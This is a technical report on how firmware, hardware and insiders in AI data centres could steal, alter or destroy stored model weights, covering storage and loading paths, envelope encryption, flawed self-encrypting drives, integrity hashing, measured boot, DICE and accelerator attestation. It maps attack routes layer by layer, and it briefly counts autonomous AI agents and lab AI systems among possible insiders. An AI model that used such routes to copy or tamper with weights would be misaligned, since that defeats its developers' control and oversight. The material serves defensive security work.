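# Firmware and Silicon Trust in AI Data Centres: Insider and Hardware-Level Threats to Stored Model Weights

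## Where model weights are stored and what runs beneath the operating system

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that a training run adjusts until the model performs well. A large model has hundreds of billions or trillions of them, which its developer saves as a set of files. Anyone who copies these files and has the right hardware can run the model without the training data or the developer's permission. In *Security*, a talk on protecting weights, Thiergart (2025) says that a thief can also remove the model's safety training. Most copies are stored in data centres, though according to Thiergart some are still on researchers' own laptops.

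The operating system normally protects a file by controlling which users and programs may open it. Firmware runs beneath the operating system. NIST, the US standards agency, defines firmware in *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) as software that provides low-level control of a device's hardware. It is stored in the device's own nonvolatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. Only the chips are beneath the firmware. The company that runs a data centre usually makes neither the firmware nor the chips and can inspect both only in part. Because both sit beneath the operating system, an attacker who controls either one may be able to reach the weights without breaking any rule that the operating system enforces.

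### From object storage to the accelerator

A weight file usually starts in object storage, which the NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) describes as the backbone of storage in an AI data centre. Object storage keeps each item whole under a unique identifier and supports essentially two operations, storing an object and retrieving it. This simplicity lets it grow very large cheaply.

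When a company starts up a copy of the model to answer requests, software fetches the files from there. NVIDIA describes two main steps, in which the software reads the weights into host memory, the ordinary memory beside the server's CPU, and then moves them into the memory of the accelerator, the chip that does the AI computation. The second step runs over PCIe, the bus that connects processors, cards and drives inside a server. The accelerator can read host memory across that bus without the CPU's help, which is called direct memory access (DMA). On current accelerators, the weights go into high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor.

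Software that loads model weights from cloud storage often downloads the files to a local drive first. Some operators add this step deliberately. AWS's *Preloading models to high-speed local storage to accelerate LLM startup* says that models often exceed 900 GB and recommends copying them from shared network storage to each server's own NVMe drive (a fast solid-state drive) before the model starts. This saves expensive waiting time, but the number of complete copies grows with the number of servers.

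Weights can reach the accelerator by different routes. *ServerlessLLM* (2024) describes a system that can load them from remote storage, local drives or copies already in host memory. *Speeding up Model Loading with fastsafetensors* (2025) presents a library that can use peer-to-peer DMA, in which the drive sends data straight to the accelerator, bypassing host memory. A defence that monitors only host memory or only the local drive would therefore miss some of the traffic.

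Security engineers distinguish three states of data. Weights are at rest on a drive or in object storage, in transit while they cross a network or a bus, and in use while they sit in working memory for a processor to compute with. Operators can encrypt weights at rest or in transit by well-established means. Protecting weights in use is harder because the accelerator has to compute with the unencrypted numbers. The main answer so far is confidential computing, which runs the work inside a hardware-isolated area meant to keep out even the server's own administrators.

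### How large the file is

The size of a model's weights is the number of parameters (individual weights) times the bytes each one takes up. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1 TB at one byte per parameter and 2 TB at two bytes. Developers often compress each parameter to four bits (half a byte), which reduces the same model to roughly 0.5 TB.

The sizes of published models roughly match their parameter counts multiplied by the bytes used per parameter. Google Cloud's *Accelerate model downloads on GKE with NVIDIA Run:ai Model Streamer* gives 141 GB for a model of about 70 billion parameters, or about two bytes each. *Kimi K3*, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters in a four-bit format, which should take 1.4 TB, but Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) reports a download of 1.56 TB. Part of the difference is the scaling factor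 that the format stores for every block of 32 numbers. The rest probably comes from the parts of the model that developers tend to keep at higher precision. The leading closed developers do not publish parameter counts, so open models are the best public guide to how much data a thief would have to copy.

NVIDIA's *Fast Model Weight Loading* uses the example of Kimi-K2.7-Code, a trillion-parameter model that takes up 554 GiB (about 595 GB) on disk. No single accelerator holds a model of this size, so the engineers spread it over 16 accelerators in two servers, with about 37 GiB on each. Someone who read the memory of one accelerator would therefore get roughly a sixteenth of the model.

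In the same example, loading the weights took 76 minutes with default settings and a little over five after tuning, or nearly 2 GB per second. A complete set of weights can therefore move within the building in minutes. Sending it out over the network takes longer. At one gigabit per second, a terabyte takes about two and a quarter hours, and Guo and Tomlinson mention that some high-security sites can limit the rate at their outgoing gateways. These limits don't slow a thief who carries the weights out on a drive, and one that holds 2 TB fits in a pocket.

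### The other computers in the server

A modern server is a collection of small computers, most of which its owner never deals with directly. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* lists 21 separately versioned firmware items for the DGX B300, a server with eight accelerators. They include firmware for Delta power supplies, a Broadcom PCIe switch, an Intel network card and Micron drives. Five kinds of component matter most for weights.

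| Component | What it does | Who writes the firmware | Where it meets the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | Lets administrators monitor, restart and reconfigure the server remotely | Often a specialist firm such as AMI | Controls how the server boots and can reach attached drives |
| UEFI firmware | Initialises the hardware and loads the operating system | Several companies in turn | Runs before any software that guards the files |
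| Network card | Moves data between the server and the network | The card's maker | Carries the weights in from storage |
| Drive controller | Turns read and write requests into operations on the storage chips | The drive's maker | Handles every byte of the local copy |
| Accelerator | Runs the model | The accelerator's maker | Holds the weights in use |

The BMC lets an administrator do remotely what a person could do standing at the machine. It has its own processor and network connection, and it keeps working when the server is off. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned that attackers could use a BMC to manipulate data on any attached storage or to disable Secure Boot, which checks that a server loads only software with an approved signature (NSA, 2023). Designers gave the BMC this kind of control deliberately, because administrators need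 it to fix a dead server from a distance.

UEFI firmware has the most complicated authorship. *Decoding UEFI Firmware* (Wilkins, Mullen and colleagues, 2023) traces how an image is typically assembled. Open-source code and the chip vendor's reference code go to an independent firmware vendor, such as AMI, Insyde or Phoenix, then to the company that designs the board, and then to the brand that sells the server. The image also picks up precompiled modules whose source code the next company may never see. The server's owner comes last and has to agree to each update, yet the paper calls the owner the "least-informed partner". This description carries some weight because its writers work for AMI, Insyde, Phoenix, Intel, Arm and Lenovo, which are themselves part of this supply chain.

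According to NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide*, administrators can update a running server's firmware through the BMC over the management network or by running a command from the server's operating system. They need the BMC's network address, a user name and a password, and they can update many servers together by listing them in one file. A few components switch to the new version only after someone cuts the power completely, either by unplugging the power supplies or through a remotely controlled power unit.

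A password alone should not be enough to install arbitrary code. According to TechTarget's summary, NIST's guidelines require the manufacturer to authenticate each update, in practice with a digital signature, and the owner to authorise it. This protection depends heavily on whether the device checks the signature correctly and on who has access to the manufacturer's signing key.

Reinstalling the operating system leaves firmware unchanged, because the installer writes to the drive and firmware sits in separate flash memory on the motherboard or on the device itself. The installer also needs the firmware to start, so malicious firmware is already running when the reinstall begins. Guo and Tomlinson write that UEFI attacks survive even a new hard drive, which is true of malicious code in the motherboard's flash chip. But they also mention a kind stored on a small boot partition of the drive,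 and replacing the drive would remove it.

### Flaws, implants, trojans and added parts

People use "compromised hardware" to mean several different things. A firmware flaw is a mistake, such as a missing check on the length of a password field. It may sit in thousands of servers for years without harming anyone, and the manufacturer can repair it with an update. A firmware implant is malicious code that somebody deliberately placed in a device. An attacker may exploit a flaw to install it, but an insider who has valid update rights or helps produce the official release may not need one. Removing an implant requires rewriting the flash memory by a route the implant does not control, or replacing the part.

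A hardware trojan is a malicious change to the circuit of a chip, made during design or manufacture. No update can remove it, because it is not software. An added component is a part that the design does not include, such as a small device on a cable or an extra chip on the board. Someone could attach it in the factory, in the data centre, or after intercepting the server on its way to the customer, a practice known as interdiction. Unlike a trojan, it should in principle show up when somebody compares the board with its drawings.

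Deliberate attacks can be hard to distinguish from accidental faults. A supplier's engineer who wants a way in can write what looks like an ordinary bug, and nobody can prove intent by reading the code. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a defective chip that passed the factory's tests returns wrong results with no error message. A changed weight is therefore not in itself a sign of an attack.

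### Who counts as an insider

An insider is someone with legitimate access, and the threat they pose to weights depends on which layer that access reaches. Staff at the AI company have the most direct access, since the researchers and engineers who train or deploy a model can often read its files with their ordinary tools, without attacking firmware.

Data centre technicians may have no account on any system that stores weights, but they can open a server, pull out a drive, plug in a device or cut the power. Cloud administrators seldom touch the machines. They work through the management network and the software that divides servers among customers, and an administrator with the BMC passwords for a whole fleet can reach many servers from one desk. If an AI company rents its servers, both groups work for another company. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" between a model's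 owner, the data centre operator and the users, in which the owner has to protect the weights on machines that the operator controls.

Engineers at suppliers may never visit the data centre. They write the firmware or design the chips, and some can get code signed as genuine, so their changes reach every customer that installs the normal updates. They would find it harder to target one particular model, and would still need a way to get the weights out. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous AI agents as insiders too, and Thiergart says the same of AI systems that work inside a lab.

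### What different kinds of evidence can show

Many claims about these threats are inferred from how systems are designed. The NSA's warning about attached storage, for example, follows from what a BMC can do and does not depend on a documented attack. Such inferences can show that an attack path exists, but not whether a particular product's safeguards block it or whether anyone has used it.

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities in a widely used BMC firmware from AMI, and nine working exploits. NVIDIA's security researchers got from the BMC into the server's operating system without a user's password for it, which shows that this route is possible in practice. But Secure Boot was off on the test machine, and several of the attacks first required a valid BMC login, so the results do not carry over directly to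 servers with other settings or with the patches that followed. The experiments also do not show how often attackers use this route.

Estimating how often firmware attacks happen requires recorded cases, which include only the attacks that somebody noticed and disclosed. Firmware attacks run below most monitoring tools, so a short list of known cases is weak evidence that few have happened, and no evidence that many have gone undetected.

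Expert judgement can draw on information that companies and governments do not publish, which makes it useful but hard to check. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading AI labs were between the second and third of the five security levels that the research organisation RAND has defined for protecting weights. Thiergart said this was a personal estimate with no public data behind it, and also co-leads a task force that aims to get labs to the fifth level. An outsider can compare such an estimate with those of other experts, but those experts may all have talked to the same few security teams.

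## What each compromised layer would expose in stored weights

An attacker who controls one component of a server gets the weights if they pass through that component unencrypted, or if the component can obtain the key. Much of this follows from the design of storage systems rather than from experiments, but researchers have analysed the encryption built into drives in the laboratory and often found it broken.

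### Two keys for one file

Cloud storage services usually protect large files with two keys, which engineers call envelope encryption. Saving the weights takes three steps:

1. The software that saves the weights generates a random data key, typically 256 bits long, and encrypts the file with it.
2. It sends the data key to a key service, which encrypts it with a second key. The second key never leaves the service. Ideally it sits in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys internally and does not export them.
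3. The software stores the encrypted data key beside the encrypted file and deletes its own unencrypted copy.

Loading them takes three more:

1. The server fetches the encrypted file and the encrypted data key, and asks the key service to decrypt the key.
2. The service checks the request against a policy, which lists the accounts and machines that may have the key. The policy can also require a second person's approval, or attestation of the firmware the server started with.
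3. If the request passes, the service returns the data key over an encrypted connection and the server decrypts the weights.

Someone who steals a drive from such a system gets an encrypted file and an encrypted key. The key needed to decrypt that key is held in another building by a key service, whose policy controls access to it. Trying every 256-bit key would take about 10^77 attempts, far more than any conceivable computer could make, so the thief cannot read the file unless the key service is also compromised.

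The arrangement also saves work, because the key service handles 32 bytes instead of a terabyte, and replacing the second key only requires re-encrypting the data key. But a server that once received the data key may have kept it, and could still use it after the second key is replaced. To prevent this, the operator would have to encrypt the whole file again under a new data key, which still would not protect copies of the file that have already been taken.

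Storage encryption protects the weights only until the server decrypts them for use. The data key and the weights are then in the server's memory, and anything that can read that memory can copy them. Confidential computing is meant to protect them at this stage.

What a compromised layer exposes depends largely on where the weights are decrypted. Many object stores decrypt a file before sending it, so only the encrypted connection protects it in transit, and the receiving server may then write it unencrypted to a local drive. Preloading, which AWS recommends, makes this mistake easy to make. If software on the host decrypts the weights instead, the drive and network card handle only encrypted data. Peer-to-peer DMA from drive to accelerator bypasses the host, so either the accelerator has to decrypt the weights or they leave the drive unencrypted.

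### What an attacker gets from each layer

If software on the host decrypts the weights and the local copy stays encrypted, a malicious drive controller handles only data it can't read. Without that encryption, it can read the whole copy but still has to get the weights out, and a drive has no network connection of its own. *Linux disk encryption and self-encrypting drives* (Brož, Čierniková and colleagues, 2026) mentions that malicious firmware could store what it gathers in a reserved area of the drive for someone to collect later. A technician who replaces failed drives would be well placed to collect it. An NVMe drive can also use direct memory access (DMA), so if the server doesn't restrict which memory each device may reach, the drive's firmware might read the decrypted weights or the data key directly from host memory.

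If the weights reach a network card unencrypted, compromised firmware on the card can copy them as they pass and send them elsewhere. Encrypting and decrypting in the host's software prevents this, but some cards do the encryption themselves to reduce the CPU's load, and those cards have the keys. AI clusters also rely heavily on remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads and writes another machine's memory without involving its CPU. A card with this access may reach memory where the weights are already decrypted. Guo and Tomlinson add that some training runs now span several data centres, so attackers can also target the links between sites.

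The BMC and the UEFI firmware seldom handle the weight file, but they control what the server runs. Through the BMC, an attacker can start the server from their own disk image and read any unencrypted drive in it. Copying the 595 GB of Kimi-K2.7-Code over the management network would take about 80 minutes at one gigabit per second, a common speed for such networks. If the weights are protected by envelope encryption, the attacker finds only ciphertext and has to wait until the server legitimately obtains the key.

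Malicious UEFI firmware runs before the operating system and can modify it as it loads. The modified system later requests the data key with the server's genuine credentials. This is the main reason to make key release depend on attestation, since a server with changed firmware should then be refused the key. Guo and Tomlinson write that UEFI attacks become feasible after a successful BMC attack, or when someone rents a whole physical server with full access to it. An operator therefore has to worry about the previous tenant as well as its own administrators.

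Encryption at rest does not protect weights from a compromised host processor. The processor performs the decryption, so it has access to the data key and, on the ordinary loading path, to every weight in turn. Confidential computing doesn't help either, because it relies on the same processor.

An accelerator holds only its share of a large model, a sixteenth in NVIDIA's example. Its firmware could probably reach more, because accelerators in one server exchange data over fast direct links. An attacker may not need malicious firmware. Guo and Tomlinson warn that the next tenant may find remnants of a job if the system doesn't properly clear the accelerator's memory afterwards. In experiments, researchers have altered weights in this memory. Such changes last until somebody reloads the model, unless a training job saves them first.

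The key service holds no weights, so a thief who controls it still needs a copy of the encrypted file. But such copies are plentiful, and the thief can also decrypt ciphertext stolen years earlier. An HSM prevents the attacker from copying out the second key, but anyone who can send it valid requests can have it decrypt one data key after another. An insider who can edit the policy can do the same by adding a machine of their own. If an AI company rents both storage and key service from one cloud provider, that provider has the ciphertext and the means to decrypt it, so some customers keep the second key in an HSM outside the provider's control.

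Disk encryption gives only limited protection against alteration. It commonly uses XTS, a mode with no built-in check for changes. *Self-encrypting deception* (Meijer and van Gastel) explains that changing the ciphertext scrambles a 16-byte block, and that the best hope is that the application notices. This turns eight weights into noise if each parameter takes two bytes, or 32 if each takes four bits. An attacker without the key can therefore damage a model but can't choose the new values, which planting a hidden behaviour would require. Authenticated encryption adds a tag that exposes any change, although a complete older version with its own valid tag still passes the check.

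| Compromised layer | Theft without encryption | Theft with envelope encryption | Alteration | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive controller | The whole local copy, but no network link | Ciphertext, unless it can read host memory | Any values if unencrypted; otherwise noise or an older version | The local copy |
| Network card | Everything that crosses the network | Ciphertext, unless it holds the connection's keys or can read decrypted memory | Any values if unencrypted; otherwise the host can detect changes | Can block loading; stored copies survive |
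| BMC | Every attached drive | Ciphertext, until it changes how the server boots | Any values if unencrypted; otherwise only after changing the boot | Local copies, and possibly the server's firmware |
| UEFI firmware | Every local copy | The data key at the next load, unless attestation blocks its release | Any values after decryption | Local copies |
| Host processor | Everything the server loads | The same | Any values before they reach the accelerator | Local copies, and anything the server may delete in object storage |
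| Accelerator | Its share of the model, possibly more | The same | Any values, until the next reload | The running copy |
| Key service | Nothing | Every copy whose ciphertext the thief has | Forged files that decrypt normally, if the attacker can also write to storage | Every copy under a deleted key |

Encryption increases the risk in the last column. An attacker who targets drives has to find every copy of a model to destroy it, whereas deleting one key makes every copy that depends on it useless, including backups. Cloud key services usually wait days or weeks before deleting a key, which gives the owner a chance to notice.

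### Drives that encrypt themselves

A circuit in a self-encrypting drive encrypts everything the server writes to it, using a disk key that the owner's password is supposed to protect. RAND's list of security controls for model weights recommends hardware-based encryption at rest. But a thief who takes a self-encrypting drive gets the encrypted data, the disk key and the firmware that guards the key, so the data's security depends on how well the manufacturer has tied the key to the password.

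In 2019 Meijer and van Gastel published a study of nine consumer solid-state drive models from Crucial, Samsung and Sandisk, which together made roughly 60% of the solid-state drives sold between 2014 and 2018. They assumed an attacker who has a switched-off drive and no password. They took firmware from the manufacturers' updates or from the drives themselves, reverse-engineered it and checked it for a fixed list of possible mistakes. On several models they confirmed their findings by taking control of the drive through a debugging port or modified firmware.

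They rated five of the nine drives as compromised: Crucial's MX100, MX200 and MX300, and Samsung's portable T3 and T5. They rated the Sandisk X600 "probably compromised". The result for Samsung's 840 EVO and 850 EVO depended on the settings, and only Samsung's 950 PRO was "probably safe".

The most common mistake, found on the MX100, MX200, T3 and T5, was that the disk key did not depend on the password. The firmware only checked the password before unlocking the drive, so an attacker who disabled the check could get in with any password. The MX300 did use the password to protect its keys, but it also kept spare copies of the master key protected by a blank password. Meijer and van Gastel blame much of this on TCG Opal, the main industry standard for such drives, which requires complicated features without showing manufacturers how to implement them. Compliance tests didn't help, because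 they check only whether a drive responds correctly to commands.

The manufacturers confirmed the findings and released or prepared updates for the models they still supported. Microsoft's BitLocker had made the problem worse by turning off its own software encryption whenever a drive supported hardware encryption. Microsoft reversed that default in a preview of the next Windows version. Seagate, whose drives were not in the study, told the vulnerability coordinators at CERT/CC that its self-encrypting drives, including enterprise models, had certified mitigations.

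Brož and colleagues tested 38 Opal drives in 2026, using only documented commands and without examining the firmware, and found smaller problems. Five drives applied their encryption mode incorrectly, so that some identical data produced identical ciphertext. Seven had a flawed random number generator, and two of those returned a repeating sequence. It isn't known whether those drives generate their disk keys the same way. Micron fixed a separate fault that could have left part of a protected area unencrypted, but several of the other drives were no longer supported and will not be fixed.

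Both studies looked at drives for laptops and desktops, so they are weak evidence about data-centre drives. Manufacturers do submit enterprise drives for independent evaluation. DigiStor (2026), for example, has written a security target, which sets out what evaluators should examine, for a line of enterprise drives built on another company's controller, made by Phison. The security target does not show that the drives passed an evaluation.

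Even a flawless self-encrypting drive protects data only while the drive is locked, and drives in a data centre are switched on and unlocked nearly all the time. According to Brož and colleagues, someone with physical access can keep such a drive powered and move its data connection to another machine. The drives also create a new way to destroy data, because anyone who reads the reset code printed on the label can use it to erase everything without the password. Ransomware can also set its own password on a drive whose owner never configured one.

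Both papers recommend software encryption, either instead of the drive's own encryption or on top of it, but they disagree about how much it slows storage. Meijer and van Gastel thought that encryption instructions in modern CPUs had removed the speed advantage of hardware encryption, while the newer paper, by Brož and colleagues, describes software encryption as a significant bottleneck for the fastest NVMe drives. The newer assessment is probably more relevant to an operator trying to load a terabyte in minutes, and it explains why hardware encryption remains tempting.

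### Signed hashes and who checks them

The usual defence against altered weights is a signed hash. A cryptographic hash function reduces a file of any size to a short digest (32 bytes for SHA-256), and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different digest. The developer signs the digest with a private key, and each server recomputes the digest and checks the signature with the matching public key. Without the signature, an attacker who can replace the file could also replace a digest stored beside it.

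Checking the model's signature catches accidental corruption and any substitution by someone without the signing key. It misses changes made before signing. It also accepts an older model whose signature is still valid, unless the server checks the version as well.

Hashing a large model takes time because functions such as SHA-256 work through the file in order. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports up to 26 seconds on a CPU for GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters and is tiny by current standards. If each of those parameters took four bytes, Kimi-K2.7-Code would take about 40 minutes at the same rate. Sentry moves the hashing to the accelerator and uses a Merkle tree. It splits the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes each block, and then hashes the digests in pairs until one remains. A terabyte would give about 122 million blocks and 27 rounds of pairing. Thousands of threads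 can hash blocks at once, and when one block changes, Sentry only has to recompute that block's digest and the 27 above it.

On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card, the version that was usually fastest ran 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU. Part of that gap comes from the method rather than the chip, because the CPU hashed sequentially when its 64 cores could also have computed a hash tree in parallel.

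*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) states that a similar approach cuts the time to check a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. This is plausible, since moving the model to the accelerator takes about three seconds at the paper's quoted PCIe rate of 32 GB per second. The paper also gives a figure of less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which could only be true of weights already in the accelerator's memory.

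The paper's stronger argument is about where the weights are checked. If the CPU verifies a file and then sends it to the accelerator, an attacker can change the weights in between. A malicious drive controller could also return the genuine file when the server checks it and an altered one when the server loads it. Hashing the weights once they are in the accelerator's memory would close this gap. The paper's example code doesn't do this, because it reads the file once to compute the hash and again to load the model.

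An integrity check on the weights proves little if the firmware beneath it is malicious. The correct digest is not secret, so compromised firmware can report it whatever the weights contain, or change the result from "invalid" to "valid". Gan and Ghodsi assume that the verifying machine is secure. Their system also copies the private key into the accelerator's memory when it signs a model, so an attacker who controls that accelerator could sign altered weights as genuine. Spoczynski and Melara count compromised accelerator firmware among the threats and propose hardware attestation as the defence. Their design could not yet provide it, but they expected a forthcoming Intel technology, TDX Connect, to do so. Checking the stored file from a second machine with different firmware gives better evidence about the file, but no evidence about what the first machine has loaded.

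### Checkpoints, backups and retired drives

The finished weight file is rarely the only copy. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware fails daily, and sometimes hourly, in the largest AI data centres, so training jobs regularly save checkpoints from which they can resume. Each checkpoint contains the full weights, usually with other numbers the training algorithm needs, and can be several times the size of the finished model. A thief would find a late checkpoint almost as useful as the final version.

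Developers then make variants. Spoczynski and Melara describe a production deployment with thousands of fine-tuned versions of its base models and several compressed ones. The compressed versions are the easiest to smuggle out because they are smaller.

RAND recommends regular backups in secure locations, both to help prevent theft and to recover from a compromise. Backups do help with recovery, but it is hard to see how they help prevent theft, because each one is another copy to steal, often in a place that fewer people watch. An offline backup protects against an attacker who deletes the weights, but if its key exists only in a key service that the attacker has also wiped, the backup cannot be decrypted.

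The same list calls for a central inventory of production models and for keeping weights off local devices. The inventory would still miss a checkpoint that a researcher once copied to a shared folder, or files that a server preloaded and never removed. Operators don't replace the keys for copies they have forgotten, and they wouldn't notice if those copies were stolen.

Model weights can remain on old drives even after they have been deleted or overwritten. Deleting a file normally removes only the reference to it, and overwriting is unreliable on flash memory because the controller spreads writes across the chips to even out wear, leaving older versions behind. With a self-encrypting drive, the owner can instantly make everything on it unreadable by having the drive replace its disk key.

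That works only if the old key is gone. Meijer and van Gastel found that about one in 20 updates to the key record on the 840 EVO left the previous record elsewhere on the chips. In ordinary office use, new data overwrote it within about a week. A drive on its way to a recycler receives no new data, so a leftover key could stay there indefinitely. Samsung told the researchers it had changed this from the 850 EVO onward. On the five drives with faulty encryption modes, Brož and colleagues could still detect patterns from the old data after a key change. They consider the practical risk very limited, and it is probably smaller still for weights, which contain few long repeats.

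With envelope encryption in software, disposal doesn't depend on the drive's firmware, because the drive only ever held ciphertext. The operator can make every copy of a model unreadable by deleting the second key, which encrypts the data key, as long as no server has kept the data key. But if several models share that second key, deleting it makes them all unreadable. To retire one model without losing the others, the operator needs a different second key for each model and a reliable record of which copies each key protects.

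## Roots of trust and attestation

A key service that requires attestation before releasing the key to a model's weights has to rely on a report from a machine it cannot inspect. The report is a signed list of hashes. The correct hashes are not secret, so the report's value depends on which component took the measurements and which holds the signing key. Guo and Tomlinson rank firmware integrity among the most significant threats to AI data centres. Their main defence at this level is a hardware root of trust, a component that everyone has to assume behaves correctly because nothing beneath it can check it.

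### Secure boot and measured boot

Secure boot stops a device from running firmware that lacks a valid signature. The chip's maker fixes a small program in read-only memory, along with a public key or the hash of one. At power-on, that program checks the signature on the first piece of updatable firmware, which checks the next piece, and so on. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs this sequence for NVIDIA's H100 accelerator. The sequence runs through three small processors inside the accelerator, and in some servers it starts with a separate security chip made by Microchip.

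Measured boot stops nothing. Each stage hashes the next one and records the result before starting it. Servers usually keep this record in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with registers that software can't simply overwrite. Software can only extend a register, which replaces the old value with a hash of the old value joined to the new measurement:

new value = H(old value || measurement)

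The preceding boot stage records the hash of malicious firmware before that firmware runs. The malicious code can add more measurements, but it can't use them to reproduce the value that genuine firmware would have produced, because that would require reversing the hash.

Protecting weights takes both secure boot and measured boot. Secure boot may run an old firmware version with a known hole because its signature is still valid. Measured boot also lets that version run, but leaves a record that a key service can use to refuse the decryption key. Measured boot alone, however, would let malicious firmware run on the servers, where it could read any unencrypted drive without needing a key.

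The name Secure Boot can be confusing because this UEFI setting checks only what UEFI loads, such as the operating system, and not the UEFI firmware itself. Checking the firmware requires a lower-level mechanism, such as Intel's Boot Guard, which starts in the processor.

### Protection, detection and recovery

NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193), published as a draft in 2017 and in final form in 2018, set three aims for every important device in a computer. Protection means accepting only authentic, authorised changes to the device's firmware and critical settings. Detection means detecting when either has been corrupted, and recovery means restoring a good copy, for example from a second flash chip. *Signed Recovery*, a guide to firmware checks, lists signed updates and Intel's BIOS Guard for protection, Boot Guard for detection, and the open-source UEFI code EDK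 II, which can restore a signed backup, for recovery.

In the draft, a computer counts as "Resilient" only if all its critical devices meet all three aims. Some devices are too simple to check themselves, so another device may do it for them, but that device must then meet the guidelines too.

The guidelines mainly address attacks that damage or disable a machine, and they fit the theft of weights less well. Restoring the firmware gets a server running again but doesn't bring back a data key that the malicious version has already sent out. The operator would also have to work out which keys the server received while it was compromised, and re-encrypt the files those keys protect.

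NIST also allows a "secure local update", in which a device accepts firmware without the usual signature check if somebody has proved they are physically present. This is useful for repairing a dead machine, and NIST insists that a remote console must not count as presence. But data centre technicians are physically present every working day, so the exception leaves room for an insider. NIST acknowledges in the draft that rogue administrators could abuse the mechanism, and relies on locks and other physical measures to prevent it.

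### How DICE turns firmware into a key

A TPM stores measurements alongside its signing keys. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) instead derives the key from the measurements, so changing a device's firmware changes its key. *Scalable Attestation of Virtualized Execution Environments in Hybrid- and Multi-Cloud* (2023) explains that DICE was originally designed for devices too small or cheap to have a TPM, and that it became popular because it is simple.

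The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) sets out the process. The manufacturer gives each device its own random number, the unique device secret (UDS). After every reset, DICE does the following:

1. It hashes the first measured code (FMC), which is the first firmware to run after DICE itself.
2. It combines that hash with the UDS to produce a new secret, the compound device identifier (CDI).
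3. It blocks all access to the UDS until the next reset and erases any traces from memory.
4. It passes the CDI to the firmware and starts it.

The manufacturer can choose between two formulas for the second step, where || means joining two values end to end:

CDI = H(UDS || H(FMC))

CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(FMC))

HMAC is a hash that takes a secret key as well as a message, and according to the specification it protects the UDS better. Both formulas are one-way, so someone who knows the CDI and the firmware can't work out the UDS. *The Lazarus Effect* (2020) concludes that any change to the first firmware gives a different CDI, and that nobody can predict the new CDI without the UDS.

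Later stages can repeat the calculation, each combining the secret it received with the hash of the next piece of firmware. A toy example shows how a change spreads. Suppose the one-way function adds the secret to the firmware's hash, squares the sum and keeps the remainder after division by 997. The device secret is 412, and three pieces of firmware have the hashes 105, 230 and 318. The first sum is 517, its square is 267,289, and the remainder, 93, is the first key. Now suppose somebody changes one byte of the first piece, and its hash becomes an unrelated number, 871.

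| Key derived after measuring | Genuine firmware | One byte changed in the first piece |
|---|---|---|
| First piece | 93 | 42 |
| Second piece | 641 | 206 |
| Third piece | 447 | 401 |

The second and third pieces are the same in both columns, but every key differs. An attacker could break this toy example by trying all 997 possible values, but trying every value of a 256-bit secret is infeasible.

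A legitimate security patch also changes the keys, so the new ones have to be certified. *A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation* (Hristozov, Wettermann and Huber, 2022) describes a common arrangement with two key pairs. The first depends only on the UDS and the earliest firmware, and serves as the device's long-term identity. The second also depends on the application firmware, and the device certifies it with the first. An ordinary update then changes only the second key pair, and the device can certify the new pair without the manufacturer's help.

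### From random challenge to storage key

The H100 gives a fairly complete picture of attestation in practice. Its verifier is a program inside a confidential virtual machine, a TEE large enough to hold an entire operating system. Combining what Gu and colleagues found with the usual use of a random challenge, one attestation goes like this:

1. The verifier picks a random number that it has never used before. The accelerator has to include it in the signed report, so nobody can record a good report today and replay it tomorrow.
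2. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates, which leads from the accelerator's attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It replaces the root it received with its own copy, in case a compromised driver supplied a false one. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates has been revoked.
3. The accelerator sends its report. This has 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration, plus the versions of the firmware and driver.
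4. The verifier checks the signature, then downloads the reference values for those versions from NVIDIA. These come in signed files with their own certificate chain, which the verifier also checks.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with the allowed values. If one doesn't match, the accelerator fails.

This process derives its signing key much as DICE does, by combining a secret that NVIDIA burns into the chip with firmware measurements. If all the checks succeed, the user can switch the accelerator into its ready state.

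The key service still needs evidence about the virtual machine, because that is where the data key will go. The virtual machine generates a fresh key pair and requests a report from the server's processor that contains a hash of the public key. The service checks this second report against its own reference values and policy. If the report passes, the service encrypts the data key with that public key, so that only the virtual machine can decrypt it. The virtual machine can then decrypt the weights and send them to the accelerator over an encrypted connection.

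In this arrangement, the key service relies on the virtual machine's measured software to check the accelerator properly, unless the owner also forwards the accelerator's report. A model spread over 16 accelerators needs 16 of these checks.

### SPDM, a common protocol for components

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) gives drives, network cards and accelerators from different companies a common way to prove their identity. DMTF, an industry association, publishes the *SPDM Specification*, whose contributors include engineers from NVIDIA, Intel, AMD, Google and several drive makers. In SPDM, one component, the requester, queries another, the responder. They first agree on a protocol version and a set of cryptographic algorithms. The requester then fetches the responder's certificates, sends it a random challenge to sign, requests its measurements and, if needed, sets up encryption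 keys for further traffic.

A device may be able to give measurements before it has proved its identity. *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (2026) explains that the SPDM standard discourages this because asking for measurements clears the record of earlier messages that the identity check depends on.

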